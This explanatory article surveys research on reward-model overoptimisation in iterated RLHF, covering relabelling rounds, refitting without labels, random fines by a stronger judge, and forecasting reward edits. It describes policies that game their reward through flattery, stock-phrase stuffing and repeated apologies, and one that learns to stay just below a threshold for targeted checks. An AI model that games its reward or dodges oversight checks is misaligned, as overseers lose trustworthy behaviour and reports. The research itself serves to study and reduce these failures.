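Wen and colleagues trained each policy against a fixed reward, and people judged its new answers only at the end. Developers can instead send those answers to raters, add the new comparisons to the preference data, refit the reward model and train again. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes this practice as widespread in industry. Its early users wanted to make reward models more reliable at high scores, where the preference data contained few examples.

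### What raters reject and what they approve again

New labels correct the reward model's own errors but not the raters' blind spots, whose effects can even grow as a result. Suppose a policy starts with 89% sound answers, 10% flattering ones and 1% stuffed with a stock phrase, and optimisation has strength β = 5 in every round. In a direct comparison with a sound answer, raters choose the flattering answer 60% of the time and the stuffed one 12% of the time. The first reward model matches the raters on flattery, scoring flattering answers 0.41 above sound ones, but mistakenly scores stuffed answers one point above sound ones. After round 1 the raters see many stuffed answers and reject them, so the refitted model scores them two points below sound ones.

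| After round | Stuffed answers | Flattering answers, restarting from the original policy | Flattering answers, continuing from the last policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 47% | 24% | 24% |
| 2 | 0% | 46% | 87% |
| 3 | 0% | 46% | 98% |

If each round restarts from the original policy, the new labels help, raising sound answers from 28% after round 1 to 54% after round 2. But flattery nearly doubles too, because it takes up part of the probability that the stuffed answers had occupied. Later rounds change nothing, because the reward model already predicts the raters perfectly. If each round continues from the last policy, optimisation applies the same 60% preference again, and flattery comes to dominate.

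The new preference data also contain less information about flattery as it spreads. Once 98% of answers are flattering, only about 4% of randomly drawn pairs contain one flattering and one sound answer. Even if the developers retrained their raters to dislike flattery, the raters would seldom see a pair that let them choose against it.

### Four rounds with a simulated rater

Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds using a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human raters. In each round, a 410-million-parameter policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model marked the better one. The researchers then trained a new proxy reward model, with 70 million parameters in most runs, and optimised a policy against it for 6,000 steps.

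In round 1, the gold reward collapsed once the policy moved more than about 200 nats from its starting point, and it ended below zero. By round 4, it stayed positive at the same distances. The best method pooled the labels from all rounds and restarted from the original policy each time. Over-optimisation shrank with each round but never disappeared, and for most methods the gains levelled off after three rounds.

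Pooling gives the round 4 reward model four times as many labels as the first one had, so part of the improvement could come from quantity alone. But reward models trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons also avoided the collapse, so labels on the policy's current answers helped even when their number stayed the same. Averaging the reward models from different rounds did about as well as using the newest one, and approached the pooled-label result only with larger reward models, of 160 million parameters.

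Starting each round from the previous round's trained policy worked worst. A policy that over-optimised in the early rounds did not recover, even though the reward model had fresh labels, and its average gold reward never rose above zero in rounds 3 and 4. Starting each round partway between the previous round's starting point and its trained policy gave steady improvement, but the worst runs still did not recover.

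The gains shrank because each round brought the proxy closer to the gold model, leaving fewer disagreements for the next labels to reveal. Average scores overstated how close the two were. When Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of scores, the proxy and the gold model diverged again under heavy optimisation in every round, fastest in the first.

As in the single-round studies, the same gold model labelled the answers and graded the policies, so the experiment could not reveal any blind spots it had. Grading with a better model than the one that labelled the answers would be enough to expose them.

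Wolf and colleagues also consider where repeated training might end, borrowing the idea of a "performatively stable" model, which stays the same when retrained on data from a policy optimised against it. Known theorems guarantee that repeated retraining reaches such a point only if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model causes a small change in the policy's answers. Reinforcement learning generally violates that condition. A stable reward model can also be a bad one. In the flattery example, the model is stable from round 2 onward because the raters keep approving what it rewards.

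Raters can also entrench a feature they don't prefer. When an unwanted feature appears in a policy's better answers, raters choose those answers for their quality, and the reward model can learn to score the feature itself highly. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) deliberately built a model with this pattern, using GPT-4.1 as the main rater. The resulting reward model scored the answer with the feature higher in 76.9% of test pairs with otherwise similar content. Repeated rounds suppressed the feature only late, and the answers then improved more slowly. Hahm and colleagues leave open whether the pattern arises in ordinary training.

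### Refitting without new labels

Fresh human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so some researchers try to keep the reward model up to date without them. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), Huang, Xia and colleagues give the reward model the policy's internal activations as well as its text. After each policy update, they refit only the final scoring layer and the small module that processes the activations. They expect the activations to show when the policy has drifted. When they sorted answers by hand into normal ones and ones that exploited the reward model, the activations were more alike within each group (average similarities of 0.75 and 0.67) than between the groups (0.45).

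The reward model selects the training pairs. In the dialogue experiments, the policy writes eight answers to each prompt, and the reward model scores them with no human judging. The highest-scoring answer becomes the winner and the lowest-scoring one the loser.

The method nevertheless improved the reward model. Its accuracy on held-out comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by AI judges, rose from 72.3% to 77.4% with one policy and 78.6% with another. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares answers, a Llama policy had a win rate of 38.2%, compared with 30.2% when the reward model was frozen. Replacing the activations with random noise lowered the win rate to 26.4%, so the activations seem to carry useful information.

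In Huang and colleagues' example of this problem, a reward model gave high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy learned to apologise repeatedly, and training collapsed. Few readers would want an apology in every answer, so the error was probably the reward model's and not the raters', and raters could have corrected it in the next round. Without raters, the correction has to come from the activations. If the apologetic answer still scores highest when the researchers build the next pair, it becomes the winner, and refitting teaches the reward model the same mistake again.

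An error that the reward model shares with its raters could even grow. Suppose raters favour flattering answers 60 to 40 and the reward model has learned this accurately. A flattering answer will then often score highest, and each new pair will record it as the winner without recording that 40% disagreed. Refitting on these pairs widens the score gap, which would amplify the blind spot without any new human judgment. The experiments did not test for this, and an AI judge with the same preference would have counted the change as a gain in accuracy.

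### Occasional checks by a better judge

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang and colleagues instead had a stronger judge check some of the policy's answers during training. They use "rent" to mean the amount by which the reward model's score exceeds the gold score. The gold score was the average of two reward models with 8 billion parameters each, while the policy and its own reward model had 1.7 billion each. Without checks, rent made up between 41% and 66% of the policies' gain in reward after 600 training steps. The gold score levelled off but did not fall.

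In the main version, every answer had the same chance of a check. An unchecked answer received the ordinary reward model's score. A checked answer received

gold score − F × max(0, rent − τ)

where F sets the size of the fine and τ is a tolerance that only the worst tenth of the starting policy's answers exceeded. In simple economic models of punishment, a 2% chance of a fine of 50 deters as well as a 20% chance of a fine of 5, because the expected fine is the same. The researchers tested this by varying the frequency and the fine together. They then had two language models from another family compare each final policy's answers with the starting policy's.

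| Checks during training | Fine F | Answers preferred to the starting policy's |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 66.6% |
| 2% of answers, at random | 50 | 67.2% |
| 5%, at random | none | 68.0% |
| 5%, at random | 20 | 70.9% |
| 20%, at random | 5 | 71.4% |
| 8%, targeted at suspicious scores | 20 | 73.1% |
| Every answer | none | 75.7% |

Frequent checks with small penalties worked better than rare checks with large ones. Each tenfold increase in frequency raised the win rate by 3.9 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 6.5), though nearly all the improvement came from raising the share of answers checked from 2% to 5%. Checking 2% of answers halved the share of the reward gain that was rent, but the answers hardly improved. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to noise, because a few very large penalties dominated each training update. Checking 5% of answers without penalties also achieved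 little, so most of the benefit came from the penalties.

The researchers targeted checks at answers that the Qwen-based reward model in use scored much higher than a Llama-based one did. They set the threshold to select 5% of answers, but the two models disagreed more as the policy drifted, and the share checked rose to 8.2%. Per check, targeting was no more effective than choosing at random. It also created a threshold that the policy could learn to stay below. Slightly more answers than expected fell just below it, an excess of 3.7% against 0.1% under random checks, although the interval for the difference just includes zero. Targeting by disagreement also misses mistakes that both reward models make, whereas random checks can select any answer.

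Two cheaper remedies did worse than having no checks. Penalising length reduced the win rate to 60.4%, and using the lower of the two reward models' scores as the reward reduced it to 61.4%.

All of this depends on the checker's judgment. Take a flattering answer that the reward model scores 0.41 above a sound one, as in the earlier example. If ordinary raters do the checking, they agree with the score, find no rent, and leave the reward at 0.41 however often they look. If a better judge puts the flattering answer a full point below the sound one, the rent is 1.41. With 5% of answers checked, a fine of 20 and no tolerance, the average reward becomes

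0.95 × 0.41 + 0.05 × (−1 − 20 × 1.41) ≈ −1.07

and optimisation now removes flattery.

The study's gold score detected agreement with users' mistakes better than the ordinary reward models did. It scored answers that adopted a user's wrong suggestion 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower than other answers, while the ordinary models scored both about the same. In policies trained without checks, the tendency to adopt wrong suggestions stayed within 9 percentage points of where it began, so the error persisted without growing. The researchers did not measure this tendency in policies trained with checks, so it is unclear whether checks would have reduced it. The gold score is also imperfect, since it comes from Skywork reward models, and Fein and colleagues found that wrong suggestions could mislead models from that series too. No people judged any answers in the study.

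Developers usually learn what a change to the reward model does only after another training run. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the effect in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, a follow-up involving some of the same researchers. They took policies trained for 600 steps, changed how much the reward model valued features such as headers and lists, and continued training. Their forecast for each feature was the covariance between that feature and the change in reward across answers to the same prompt. This is close to the quantity that governs agreement in Shapira and colleagues' formula. The forecast got the direction right for all 20 changes on which it gave a consistent prediction.

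Forecasts of rent did not stay accurate for as long. They ranked 13 earlier remedies, including checks and length penalties, almost perfectly by their early effects, but by step 200 the ranking of the new edits had reversed. Two edits that made headers less valuable and closing summaries more valuable caused answer length to grow uncontrollably, with 48% and 30% of answers, respectively, reaching the limit. A refitted reward model can therefore look better early in the next round but be a worse choice by the end of it.

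Human experts could not easily replace the gold model during training. A run of 600 steps produced about 307,000 answers, so checking 5% of them would require about 15,000 judgments. At ten minutes each, that is roughly 2,560 hours of work. The run took about eight hours, so about 320 experts would have had to work throughout.

Experts could more realistically judge a sample between rounds, but their labels would need extra weight. Suppose experts choose the flattering answer in 5% of comparisons and ordinary raters choose it in 60%. If all labels count equally, experts must supply more than 18% of them for the pooled labels to favour the less flattering answer overall. If developers count each expert label ten times, a little over 2% is enough.
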